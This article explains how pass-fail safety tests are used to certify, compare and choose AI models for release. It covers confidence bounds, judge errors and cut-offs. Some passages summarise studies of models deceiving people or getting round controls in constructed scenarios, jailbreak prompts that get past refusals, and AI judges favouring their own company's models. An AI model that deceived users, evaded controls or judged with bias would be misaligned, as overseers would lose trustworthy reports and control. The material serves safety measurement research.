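# Ranking AI models and choosing deployments from pass-fail safety tests

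## What a pass-fail safety test records and what it is used to decide

A pass-fail safety test gives an AI model a request or task that could lead to harm and records its response as a pass or a fail. For example, a chatbot asked for help poisoning someone passes if it declines and fails if it helps. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, run hundreds or thousands of these tests before a release. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reports that every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before it deploys a new model, and that regulators have begun to treat them as their main evidence. People also use the totals to rank models and choose which one to release, but pass-fail results support some of these conclusions much better than others.

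An item is one prompt or task that every model under test has to answer. A test suite is a set of items, or of whole tests, that evaluators use together. The judge, which can be a person, a fixed rule or another model, marks each response as a pass or a fail. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares this kind of testing to a school exam in which every candidate answers the same questions and the questions don't change over time.

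### A small response matrix

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, describes the result of every evaluation as a response matrix, a table with a row for each system and a column for each item. The invented example below has three models and six items, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Items 1 to 3 are direct requests for harmful help, and items 4 to 6 make the same requests inside a role-play.

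| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4/6 |
| Model Y | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4/6 |
| Model Z | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5/6 |

X and Y have the same pass rate, and a leaderboard would show them level. Yet X fails only in role-play and Y only when the user asks outright, so they have no failed item in common. Items 1 and 6 do nothing to order the models, because all three pass them. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, say the same of real suites: only the items on which models disagree help to rank them. (Item response theory is a family of statistical models that explain each mark by a property of the model and properties of the item.)

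The failure rate is the probability that a model fails under a stated set of items, sampling procedure and judge. Changing those conditions can change the rate even if the model stays the same. Suppose that nine in ten harmful requests are blunt and one in ten is a role-play, and that the fractions in the table are the true failure rates. X then fails 0.1 × 2/3 of the time, about 7%, and Y fails 0.9 × 2/3 of the time, or 60%. If the proportions are reversed, X fails 60% of the time and Y about 7%.

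According to Kaur, an observed harm rate depends on the model, the way testers try to draw out harm, the scoring rule, the threat they have in mind and the sampling protocol. Changing any of the last four changes the rate even if the model stays the same. For example, in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several leading models earned "Very Good" or "Good" ratings in standard use on AILuminate, a suite from the industry consortium MLCommons. Every model tested did worse against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI deliberately built the main set of safety conversations in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) around cases that its existing models were handling badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Comparing a failure rate from that set with one from ordinary conversations is therefore of little use.

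A row of the matrix can also stand for a model together with its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and handles its errors. Stanford AIMS Lab counts the two as one subject when the items are tasks for an agent. A pass is then a result for the combination, and the same model may fail with a different scaffold.

### What counts as a pass

Pass-fail scoring is popular partly because it is cheap. Spagliardi and colleagues ran 29 models through two multiple-choice suites in a day for about $100, producing roughly 370,000 marks. Pass-fail scoring is also easy to automate and puts very different suites into one format, but the judge's threshold discards detail about severity. The suites differ considerably in what they reward. The first four rows below follow Spagliardi and colleagues' coding, and the last follows Kaur's description.

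| Suite | Items | What the model faces | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 400 | Direct requests for harmful help | The judge puts the response in its safest category |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | Blunt requests in five areas of severe harm | The judge puts the response in its safest category |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | Adversarial prompts across 314 kinds of risk | The judge puts the response in its safest category |
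| WMDP, biology part | 1,273 | Multiple-choice questions on biology that bears on weapons | The model does not pick the correct answer |
| XSTest, safe prompts | 250 | Harmless requests | The model answers |

A pass on HarmBench reflects how a model behaves, but a model can pass a WMDP item because it knows no biology. XSTest measures over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it looks harmful. A program that refused every request would get a perfect score on HarmBench and fail all of XSTest, so a perfect score on harmful items alone is weak evidence that a model is good. OpenAI reports over-refusal alongside its safe completion rate, the share of responses that its policies allow. Anthropic also reports harmless responses and over-refusal separately for Claude Opus 5.

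Pass-fail marks also suit rules that set numerical thresholds. One example is the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for generative AI services that took effect in November 2025. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of the 31 listed risks. On further samples of at least 300 questions each, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer. The verdict is "compliant" if these and the other requirements for model output are met, and "non-compliant" otherwise.

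### Certification, comparison and decision

Suppose two models are candidates for release. Candidate A fails 0 of 500 items and candidate B fails 3 of the same 500, with one response to each item and the same judge. B is more useful because it completes more of the legitimate work that users bring to it.

People use results like these to answer three different questions. Certification means determining whether one model's failure rate is below a limit. Comparison means determining which model is safer. Decision means choosing which model to deploy, or whether to delay or release nothing if those options are available.

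Certification usually relies on a confidence bound, the highest failure rate that remains plausible after the test. For a model with no failures, the 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which the model would still have a 5% chance of passing every item. If the 500 items behave as independent draws, A's bound satisfies (1 − p)<sup>500</sup> = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.6%. B failed three items, so its bound is about 1.5%. Under a limit of 1%, the test certifies A but not B. B's true rate may still be below 1%, since its observed rate is 0.6%, but three failures in 500 items are too little evidence to rule out a rate above the limit.

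A pass threshold applied to the observed share is looser than the same threshold applied to the bound. The Chinese standard applies its 90% threshold to the share of acceptable answers in the sample. By a binomial calculation, a model that gives acceptable answers 89% of the time would reach 90% on a sample of 1,000 questions about one time in six.

Changing the limit can change whether the candidates are certified, but not how they compare with each other. Both meet a 2% limit, and neither meets a 0.5% limit. With either limit, A has three fewer failures than B. This only suggests that A is safer, because if the two had equal failure rates, three failures assigned at random between them would all go to B one time in eight. A clear difference between the candidates also doesn't mean that either meets the limit. If A had failed 50 items and B 100, A would clearly be safer on this suite, but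 both would be far above a 1% limit.

Ranking models can also require far more testing than certifying one. In Kaur's calculations, if a model has a 1% harm rate, requiring 299 prompts with no harmful responses keeps the chance of wrongly certifying it below 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a second model has half that harm rate, testers need about 3,679 prompts for each model.

Some public grades combine certification against a fixed limit with comparison between systems. On AILuminate, a system earns "Excellent" if fewer than 0.1% of its responses violate the standard, which is a fixed limit. MLCommons defines the lower grades by comparison, so a "Good" system has between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violations as a reference system. The reference is made from the two best-performing open-weight models with under 15 billion parameters, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose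 AI chat model*. A buyer who knows only that a chatbot is "Good" can't work out how often it fails, only how it compares with two small models.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova and colleagues ask when an attack success rate, the share of attacks that draw out a harmful response, counts as a measurement of a system's safety at all. According to Kaur, they found that the conditions for a valid comparison rarely hold. A and B were at least tested on the same items and scored by the same judge, but figures from two companies' system cards often come from different items and different judges.

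### Prior odds, likelihood ratios and the choice to release

A decision also requires a judgment of how likely each model is to be acceptable and how serious mistakes would be. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) treats acceptability as a property of the model that tests detect only imperfectly, so a test can fail a good model or pass a bad one. A rule that requires a pass on every test can reject many models that would have served users well, and it would reject B regardless of its merits.

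Prior odds express what an evaluator believes before seeing the test result. Suppose each candidate model has a failure rate of either 1%, which is too high, or 0.5%, which is acceptable. If the evaluator expects one in five candidates to have the higher rate, based on experience with similar models, the prior odds that a candidate is unacceptable are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25.

The likelihood ratio measures how far the result should shift those odds. It is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. For A's clean record, the ratio is 0.99<sup>500</sup> / 0.995<sup>500</sup> ≈ 0.08, so a clean record is about 12 times as probable under the acceptable model as under the unacceptable one. The base-2 logarithm of that factor, about 3.6, is the evidence in bits. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives new odds of 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.02, so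 the chance that A is unacceptable falls from 20% to about 2%.

B's three failures give a likelihood ratio of about 0.65 between the same two hypotheses. This still slightly favours the acceptable rate, since a model with a 1% failure rate would fail five items on average. The odds for B are about 0.16.

These figures depend heavily on which failure rates the evaluator compares. For rare harms, a clean run of 520 prompts provides almost no evidence. When Kaur compares a harm rate of 0.1% with one of 0.05%, such a run has a likelihood ratio of 0.77, so prior odds of 0.25 would fall only to 0.19.

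Under Kaur's release rule, an evaluator should deploy a model if the odds that it is unsafe, after the test, are at most 1/r, where r is how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. If r is 20, the ceiling is 0.05, so A, with odds of 0.02, is released and B, with odds of 0.16, is held back. But B is the more useful model, so delaying it does more harm. If delaying B is four times as bad as delaying A, r falls to 5 for B and the ceiling rises to 0.2, so B can be released too, even though the 500 marks have not changed.

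That rule applies to one model at a time, so it can't be used to choose between two models that both meet it. At the observed rates, B fails six more times than A per 1,000 requests of the kind in the suite. If one real request in 10,000 is of that kind, B would produce six more failures in ten million requests, which must be weighed against the value of its extra usefulness over those ten million. That usefulness might outweigh six insulting replies but would not outweigh six working protocols for a pathogen, and a pass-fail suite can score both kinds of failure as zero.

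The best option may not have a row in the matrix. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra without the system-level safeguards used in its products, to check the behaviour of the underlying model. A company choosing between A and B could also release B behind a filter that blocks some of its harmful replies, but the 500 results do not directly measure that combination.

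## How a response is scored as a pass or a fail

Producing a pass-fail mark takes two steps. A judge first forms an impression of the response, which may be a score, a category or just a sense of how bad it is. A cut-off then converts that impression into a one or a zero.

Some evaluators first score a response and then apply a threshold to decide whether it passes. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) puts models into invented scenarios that give them a reason to deceive people or get round controls. A judge model then answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it contains false promises. A weighted share of yes answers above 0.3 counts as a failure. In *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents do everyday tasks such as planning a trip, and a judge scores each part of their work from 1 to 5.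 An agent passes if its weighted average is at least 85% of the maximum and no part scores below 3.

Many safety judges return only "safe" or "unsafe", without a score. The wording of their instructions still sets a cut-off, but evaluators can't adjust it afterwards to see how the results would change.

### What the cut-off discards

Suppose three models answer a request for help with a poisoning. The first refuses, the second refuses but names a suitable chemical, and the third gives full instructions. A strict cut-off fails the second and third, while a lenient one passes the first and second, so either way two different responses get the same score.

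For scores that follow a normal distribution, the size of this loss is easy to work out. Let the scores have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of 1, and let a response pass if it scores above c. The distance from the cut-off to the mean is z = μ − c, and the pass rate q is the share of the normal curve that lies above c. If μ rises by a small amount d, the pass rate rises by φ(z) × d, where φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z. The pass rate from n marks has a variance of q(1 − q)/n, so an estimate of μ from the marks has a variance of q(1 − q)/(nφ(z)²). The average of the n original scores has a variance of only 1/n. Dividing the second variance by the first gives the share of information that the marks keep:

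share kept = φ(z)² / (q(1 − q))

| Pass rate | Share of information kept | Marks needed to match 100 scores |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 157 |
| 90% | 34% | 292 |
| 99% | 7% | about 1,400 |
| 99.9% | 1% | about 8,800 |

Pass-fail scoring loses the most information at high pass rates, because nearly every response then gets a one, whether it barely passed or was far above the cut-off. This is a problem for safety testing, since the models people most want to compare often pass almost everything.

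The formula assumes that the scores are independent and normally distributed, that the models differ only in their mean, and that the standard deviation and cut-off are known and fixed. It also assumes that the evaluator wants to know the mean, which is often untrue in safety testing. Suppose one model scores 9 out of 10 on 99% of requests and 0 on the rest, while another always scores 8.5. The first has the higher mean, 8.91, but it is also the only one that ever does anything terrible. Pass-fail marks with a cut-off of 5 correctly rank the second model higher.

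Evaluators could estimate the rate of severe failures from the mean and spread of the scores, but the estimate would depend on the shape of the distribution far from where most of the data lie. If a model's mean is four standard deviations above the cut-off and its scores are normally distributed, it fails about 3 times in 100,000. If the scores have the same standard deviation but follow a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which is also bell-shaped but has fatter tails, it fails about 240 times in 100,000. A few hundred scores would rarely be enough to tell which distribution is right. It therefore makes sense to keep the scores and also count the responses that fall below a cut-off for severe harm.

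*Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (Besanson and Todeschini, 2026) gives a small illustration of how reducing ratings to two categories loses information and how moving the line between them changes the result. The survey asked 170 people to rate from 1 to 5 how important accuracy was in the AI tools they used at work and at home. The share who called it "extremely important" was 15 percentage points higher for work. The gap was 34 points when "very important" was also counted, and 24 points when "moderately important" was counted too. The paired test statistic was about 8.8 when the test used all five ratings and about 4.6 when it used only whether people chose the top rating. Test statistics grow with the square root of the sample size, so this weakened the evidence roughly as much as discarding three quarters of the respondents.

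### What a third grade adds

In *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, Cole (2026) asks what pass-fail marks would miss even with unlimited data. Cole writes about judges whose marks serve as rewards in training, but the argument also applies to comparing two models.

Two models with different score distributions can have the same pass rate. For example, if the cut-off is 60 and scores are normally distributed, model M might have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, and model N a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 20. Both means are one standard deviation above the cut-off, so both models pass 84% of the time, and collecting more pass-fail results won't distinguish them. A second cut-off at 40, which lets the judge call a response good, partly good or bad, would distinguish them, because M scores below 40 about 0.13% of the time and N about 2.3%, or 17 times as often.

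N's scores are M's scores stretched to twice their distance from the cut-off. Stretching never moves a score across the cut-off, so every mark stays the same. Cole proves that when scores are normally distributed, stretches are the only changes that preserve the probabilities of all the marks. If the judge marks several criteria, each can have its own stretch, and the stretches can't be detected even from the full table of which criteria pass together.

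If the scores are normally distributed, a second cut-off makes it possible to work out both their mean and their standard deviation. The share of scores below each cut-off shows how many standard deviations that cut-off is from the mean. The two cut-offs are two standard deviations apart for M and one for N. Since they are 20 points apart, the standard deviation is 10 for M and 20 for N, and the means can then be calculated. A fourth or fifth grade isn't needed to determine them. If the scores aren't normal, extra grades narrow the range of possible distributions but don't identify a single one.

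To test this, Cole trained a small open model on mathematics problems (MATH) and science problems (SciBench). A larger model graded each response 0, 0.5 or 1 on seven criteria. Cole fitted normal distributions to these grades and stretched one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5, which gave 14 cases across the two subjects. All 14 stretches changed the probabilities of the three grades, but none changed the probabilities of a pass or a fail when Cole merged 0 and 0.5 into a single fail. Using the three grades, a statistical test on 1,024 responses detected each stretch at least 96.5% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 5%. This is a best case, because the test used the exact distributions, which a real evaluator would have to estimate. Cole also built the stretches by hand and didn't observe them in ordinary training.

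Some changes stay hidden however many grades the judge uses. A response can get worse without dropping to a lower grade. More worryingly, a change can raise the score on every criterion in proportion to how strongly that criterion normally tracks overall quality. This looks exactly like a better model, even when the judge gives continuous scores. Cole's example is a flattering style that the judge scores as competence. In one constructed case, two versions of a model had identical tables of grades, although their predicted accuracy differed by 18 percentage points. Four searches through real responses found no exact case of this, but the only defence Cole offers is evidence from outside the judge, such as known correct answers or an independent check.

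That second result relies on a model in which a single underlying quality drives all the criteria, and this model did not always fit. On MATH and SciBench, it predicted the shares of each grade much better than assuming that training had changed nothing. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, it did worse than that assumption, with an error of 0.142 against 0.106. Cole suggests that medical tasks are so varied that the criteria move separately. A safety suite that mixes insults, fraud and weapons might well have the same problem. The case for a third grade is unaffected, because it assumes normally distributed scores but not a single underlying quality.

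More grades also have drawbacks. Every extra line between grades has to stay in the same place, and Cole's lines drifted during training by far more than chance would explain. A rarely used grade gives little information, and for one criterion the judge gave the middle grade only 7% of the time.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *CalibratedRubric* that the right scale depends on the task. They consider pass-fail marks fine for checking whether a response contains a required piece of evidence, but poor for grading the quality of a recommendation. For high-risk tasks, they subtract 0.3 or 0.5 for a violation because an ordinary pass-fail average treats a serious breach like any other missed point. Their main experiments did not use ordered grades, so the paper provides better evidence for weighting violations than for adding grades.

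The easiest alternative for a safety suite is probably to record two marks for each response, one for any violation and one for a severe violation. The two marks give three grades (no violation, violation and severe violation), and each mark can still have its own limit. A judge could also give a probability that the response is harmful, which would need the scoring rules that forecasters use.

### Whether the cut-off changes the ranking

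A cut-off can discard information and still put models in the right order. Huang and colleagues checked this by rescoring 1,463 runs with each of five cut-offs. The runs came from 19 combinations of a model and its agent software, and each combination attempted the same 77 tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed by four of the leading combinations, followed by the figures for all 19. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical.

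| | 75% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.7 | 75.3 | 54.5 | 33.8 | 11.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 81.8 | 74.0 | 54.5 | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.2 | 68.8 | 49.4 | 29.9 | 13.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.0 | 67.5 | 49.4 | 33.8 | 10.4 |
| All 19 combinations | 53.9 | 44.1 | 31.7 | 18.4 | 7.4 |
| Rank correlation with the 85% cut-off | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
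| Rank correlation with the mean score | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

The pass rate falls by a factor of seven from left to right, but the ranking barely changes until the last column, where so few runs pass that the marks carry little information. If the scores were normally distributed, the marks would keep about 59% of the information at the 85% cut-off and 29% at the 95% cut-off.

Models with similar scores change places as the cut-off changes. GPT-6.1 Sol is four tasks ahead of GPT-6 Astra at a cut-off of 75%, level at 85%, three behind at 90% and two ahead at 95%. With only 77 tasks, gaps of this size could easily be chance, so the data don't show which model is better, and their ranking depends on the cut-off.

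Pass rates and mean scores can also rank models very differently. GPT-6 Sol in the Qwen Code agent software ranks 17th of the 19 by mean score but 8th by pass rate. It seems to complete a fair number of tasks well and do very badly on others. The better ranking depends on whether a user cares more about finished work or about avoiding very bad results. The rule that no part may score below 3 is meant to catch work with one very weak part, but removing it let through only five more runs.

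*EverydayBench* measures the quality of work, but Kumarage and colleagues ran a similar check on risky behaviour, with 11 models and 1,052 scenarios. They moved their cut-off from 0.1 to 0.5 in steps of 0.05, and the rank correlation between any two cut-offs stayed above 0.95. The safest model was glm-5 at every cut-off. They report that Qwen3-235B was always the riskiest, but their figures show glm-4.7 as riskier at both ends of the range, by 89.6% to 87.4% at 0.1 and by 51.3% to 49.7% at 0.5.

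The gaps between models' failure rates varied much more with the cut-off than the models' order did. At a cut-off of 0.1, Qwen3-235B failed 1.8 times as often as glm-5. At 0.5 it failed 17 times as often, because glm-5's failure rate had dropped to 2.9%. A claim that one model is "five times safer" than another therefore means little without the cut-off. Kumarage and colleagues also found no natural gap in the scores between safe and unsafe behaviour, so choosing a cut-off requires judging how much risk to accept.

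There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, the cut-off analysis doesn't fit the paper's main results. It has glm-5 scoring above 0.1 in 48% of scenarios, but in the main results glm-5 triggered at least one checklist item in only 26%. A response that triggers nothing scores zero, so both figures can be right only if the two analyses used different scores. Second, the analysis tested no cut-off above 0.5. In the main results, glm-5 fails less often than the runner-up, MiniMax-M2.5, at the usual cut-off of 0.3. But the worst 5% of glm-5's responses score 0.714 or more, against 0.672 or more for MiniMax-M2.5, so the two would probably swap places at a cut-off of 0.7.

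High rank correlations are also easier to get when the models' scores are far apart. The failure rates of these 11 models ranged from 14% to 73%, and the pass rates in *EverydayBench* ranged from 9% to 55%. Two release candidates that both pass 99% of a safety suite are much harder to rank, and neither study tested such a case.

### How judge errors distort the failure rate

So far the judge's impression has been taken as correct. Let α be a model's true failure rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that it marks as failures, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly marks as failures. Of 1,000 responses, 1,000 × α are real failures, and the judge catches a fraction TPR of them. The other 1,000 × (1 − α) are acceptable, and the judge wrongly fails a fraction FPR of those. Adding the two groups and dividing by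 1,000 gives the rate that the evaluator can expect to see:

observed rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

This holds for one response per item, since counting the worst of several attempts measures something else.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* uses this equation to show how a judge can make equally unsafe systems look different. In its example, two systems each produce harmful responses half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, but the observed rate is 0.46 for the first system and 0.60 for the second. The judge must therefore have a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. Out of 1,000 responses from the first system, it correctly fails 380 of the 500 harmful ones and wrongly fails 80 others, for a total of 460. For the second, it correctly fails 450 and wrongly fails 150, for a total of 600. The judge makes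 200 mistakes on each system, but most are missed failures on the first and false alarms on the second.

This can happen with real models. The same paper cites a study in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for harm. They rarely made this mistake with other models.

False alarms matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose a judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05, and a model truly fails 1% of the time. The observed failure rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99, or 5.9%, and about 85% of the recorded failures are false alarms. A model that truly fails half as often has an observed rate of 5.4%. This gap is so small that a slight difference in the judge's FPR between the two models could easily reverse their order.

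### Correcting for judge errors

If the error rates are known, the equation can be solved for the true rate:

α = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the two systems above, this gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60, which both equal 0.5. But the correction needs each system's own error rates. If an evaluator instead used the judge's average rates, a TPR of 0.83 and an FPR of 0.23, the corrected figures would be 0.38 and 0.62, and the false gap would grow from 14 points to 23. *Comparison requires valid measurement* therefore recommends that evaluators report a judge's accuracy separately for each system they test.

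The correction also makes the estimate noisier. Dividing by TPR − FPR magnifies chance variation along with everything else, so the variance becomes

observed rate × (1 − observed rate) / (n × (TPR − FPR)²)

For the two systems in the example, this is about 2.7 times the variance with a perfect judge, so the evaluator needs about 2.7 times as many responses for the same precision. For the model that fails 1% of the time, the factor is 7.7. With 1,000 responses, the standard error for that model is about 0.9 percentage points, almost as large as the failure rate. The observed rate may fall below the FPR by chance, which makes the corrected estimate negative.

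This correction still assumes that the error rates are known exactly, but in practice someone has to estimate them from responses with trusted labels. If the FPR of 0.05 came from 200 acceptable responses, its uncertainty would add a standard error of about 1.8 points to the corrected rate. Testing the model on more items would not reduce that error. When failures are rare, it is therefore better to label more acceptable responses, to estimate the FPR more precisely, than to label more harmful ones.

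Another way to estimate a judge's error rates is to plant mistakes. Huang and colleagues altered claims and citations in agents' work to test whether their judge would detect the changes. It flagged 428 of 472 planted faults (91%), but also 14 of 120 unaltered claims (12%). These rates apply to the judge's citation check, not its final marks. The same method could work for safety judges, as long as the planted failures resemble models' real failures.

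### Whether a judge gives the same mark twice

A judge's error rates also depend on its instructions. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave judge models a written safety policy and records of AI agents' actions, and asked whether each agent had acted safely. They then reworded the policy, and three human annotators had to confirm that its meaning hadn't changed. They also tried a strict and a lenient version that did differ in meaning. Some verdicts change even when the same prompt is run again, so the third column below counts only the changes beyond that baseline.

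| Judge | Verdicts that changed on a rerun | Extra changes after equivalent rewording | Changes from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

The last column shows the effect of moving the judge's cut-off between safe and unsafe. Nearly all the verdicts that changed went from unsafe to safe, as they should, but a very large number changed. Two companies whose policies differ in strictness could therefore report very different failure rates for the same behaviour.

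The changes after equivalent rewording are smaller, but they are unjustified because the policy's meaning stays the same. Moving a policy's exceptions to the front changed an extra 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts. The changes for GPT-5.4-mini were too few to rule out chance. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only large judge in the study, had no extra changes, which suggests that this problem may shrink as judges improve.

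Rerunning the same judge can change the result when two candidates are close. Candidates A and B from the previous section differed by three failures in 500 items. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, the most consistent judge here on reruns, would change three or four marks in 500 at its measured rate. Many of the cases in the study were deliberately ambiguous, so a judge would probably be more consistent on plain refusals. But anyone who relies on a gap of three failures should at least run the judge again, and preferably read the three responses.

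More detailed instructions seem to help judges score more consistently. Huang and colleagues had judges score the same 50 pieces of work five times. The standard deviation of the scores was 4.5 points for a judge with one general prompt and 1.4 points for their full judge, which had a specific scoring guide for each task and the results of automatic checks.

### Judges from the same company as the model

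A judge can be perfectly consistent and still favour some models over others. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, took 50 medical conversations and deleted the second half of the user's last message. A model passed if it noticed that information was missing or expressed appropriate doubt, and failed if it gave a confident answer. Four models responded, and the same four judged all the responses.

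| Model | Failure rate with GPT-5.5 as judge | Failure rate with the three judges from other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 33% |

GPT-5.5 came second when it judged itself and third when the others judged it. Part of this 16-point difference arose because GPT-5.5 was the most lenient judge of everyone's work. After Afrasyab adjusted for that, about 10 points remained, but with only 50 conversations this could be chance. Across all four companies together, judges tended to favour their own company's model (p = 0.04), although Claude Opus 4.8 showed no sign of favouring itself. The data can't show whether a judge favours its company's models in general or just answers in the style it would write itself.

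The problem arose when GPT-5.5 was the only judge of its own responses. A practical remedy is to have several judges score every model. When all four judges did so, the ranking stayed the same whichever judge Afrasyab removed.

But agreement among judges doesn't make them right. Two independent clinicians marked a sample of 50 responses without knowing which model had written them. The stricter clinician passed 52% and the other 70%, while the four AI judges passed between 66% and 84%. Judged against the stricter clinician's marks, GPT-5.5 caught 7 of the 24 failures, a TPR of 0.29, and wrongly failed 1 of the 26 acceptable responses. Judged against the other clinician's marks, it caught 6 of 15. The clinicians disagreed on 13 of the 50 responses, so there is no single true error rate to use in the correction. Some of the prompts were also flawed. Afrasyab checked the 33 different prompts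 in the sample and found that 14 could still be answered properly after the deletion, so a confident answer to those may have been fine.

With a panel of judges, the number of votes needed for a pass is another cut-off. When a pass needed two of the four votes, the panel caught 8 of the 24 responses that the stricter clinician failed, and it also failed 1 acceptable response. When a pass needed all four votes, the panel caught 16 and failed 3 acceptable responses. On its own, Grok 4.3, the strictest of the four judges, caught 15 and failed 2 acceptable responses.

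## Why one run per prompt can give the wrong order

Even with a perfect judge, running the same test twice can give different marks. A language model draws each word, or piece of a word, from a list of likely continuations, so it may refuse a request on one run and comply on the next. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws the less likely ones. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely one, but small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the text. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) reports that across five runs at temperature zero, the open model Llama 3.1 8B gave identical responses to 73% of prompts, while Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 18%.

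Each prompt therefore has its own failure probability, p, and one run shows only whether the model failed that time. A model passes a prompt with a p of 5% about 19 times in 20, so a single pass doesn't show whether p is 5% or zero. Candidate B from the first section failed 3 of 500 prompts with one response to each. It might fail those three prompts every time, or it might have a 0.6% chance of failing each prompt, and one run per prompt isn't enough to tell which.

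### Three ways to combine runs

Suppose an evaluator runs each prompt k times under the same conditions, and the runs are independent. The evaluator can turn the k marks into one result in three common ways.

| Rule | Expected result for a prompt | Question about deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Average the marks | p | What share of requests like these will end in a failure? |
| Fail if any run fails | 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup> | Will someone who tries k times get at least one harmful response? |
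| Fail only if every run fails | p<sup>k</sup> | Will k attempts go by without one acceptable response? |

The choice of rule can reverse the order of two models. In a new invented example, model X always fails 10% of prompts and never fails the rest, while model Y has a 5% chance of failing each prompt.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| One run per prompt | 10% | 5% |
| Average of 20 runs | 10% | 5% |
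| Any failure in 20 runs | 10% | 64% |
| Failure in all 20 runs | 10% | practically 0% |

Y's chance of passing a prompt 20 times in a row is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%, so it fails at least once on about 64% of prompts. X still fails on 10%, because rerunning a prompt never changes X's answer. The order reverses on the third run, when the share of prompts that Y has failed at least once rises from 9.75% to 14.3%.

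If many people each send one request, Y is better because it produces half as many failures. X is better when one person can keep retrying the same prompt, because 90% of the prompts never make it fail, while Y eventually fails on every prompt, after 20 attempts on average. The any-failure rule also suits an agent that does the same job every night and must never get it wrong.

The all-failures rule is useful for measuring over-refusal, where the prompts are harmless and a failure is a refusal. X never answers 10% of requests, however often the user tries again, while Y's users usually need only one more attempt after a refusal.

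One run per prompt gives an unbiased estimate of a model's average failure rate, so it is suitable for comparing how often models fail overall. It can give the wrong order when the question is about repeated attempts. Failing a prompt if any of its runs fails has a drawback too, because the judge's false alarms add up. If a judge wrongly fails 1% of acceptable responses, then over 20 runs it will record at least one failure for about 18% of prompts on which every response was acceptable.

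### How much models vary from run to run

Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures, and a judge graded the 70,080 responses as refusals, partial answers or compliance. Between 18% and 28% of prompts, depending on the model, received more than one grade.

On Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the most common grade across all 20 runs for 92.5% of prompts. Three runs raised this to 95.1% and ten runs to 97.8%. These figures combine runs at different temperatures, which most tests don't do. When the temperature was fixed, one run matched the majority grade of five runs for 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0.

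With pass-fail marks, the average share of prompts with mixed grades falls from 24.9% to 17.8% if a partial answer counts as a failure, and to 11.4% if it counts as a pass. The variation also depends heavily on the subject. On 89% of the 112 requests that Larsen classed as about copyright, fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed. None of the 15 self-harm prompts varied that much. The larger models that companies now deploy may behave differently from these four.

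Agreement with the majority is also a weak test of safety. If a model refuses a prompt in 13 of 20 runs and complies in 7, its majority grade is refusal, but a user who keeps trying would soon get the harmful answer. Larsen looked at the 454 model-prompt pairs with at least one full compliance in 20 runs. For the median pair, a user would need two attempts on average to get a compliant response.

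Two of the models differ somewhat like X and Y. Gemma 3 12B refused least often, in 78.5% of responses, but was the most consistent, with mixed grades on 18% of prompts. Qwen3 8B refused in 92.5% of responses and had mixed grades on 28% of prompts. These average refusal rates don't show which model would better resist repeated attempts.

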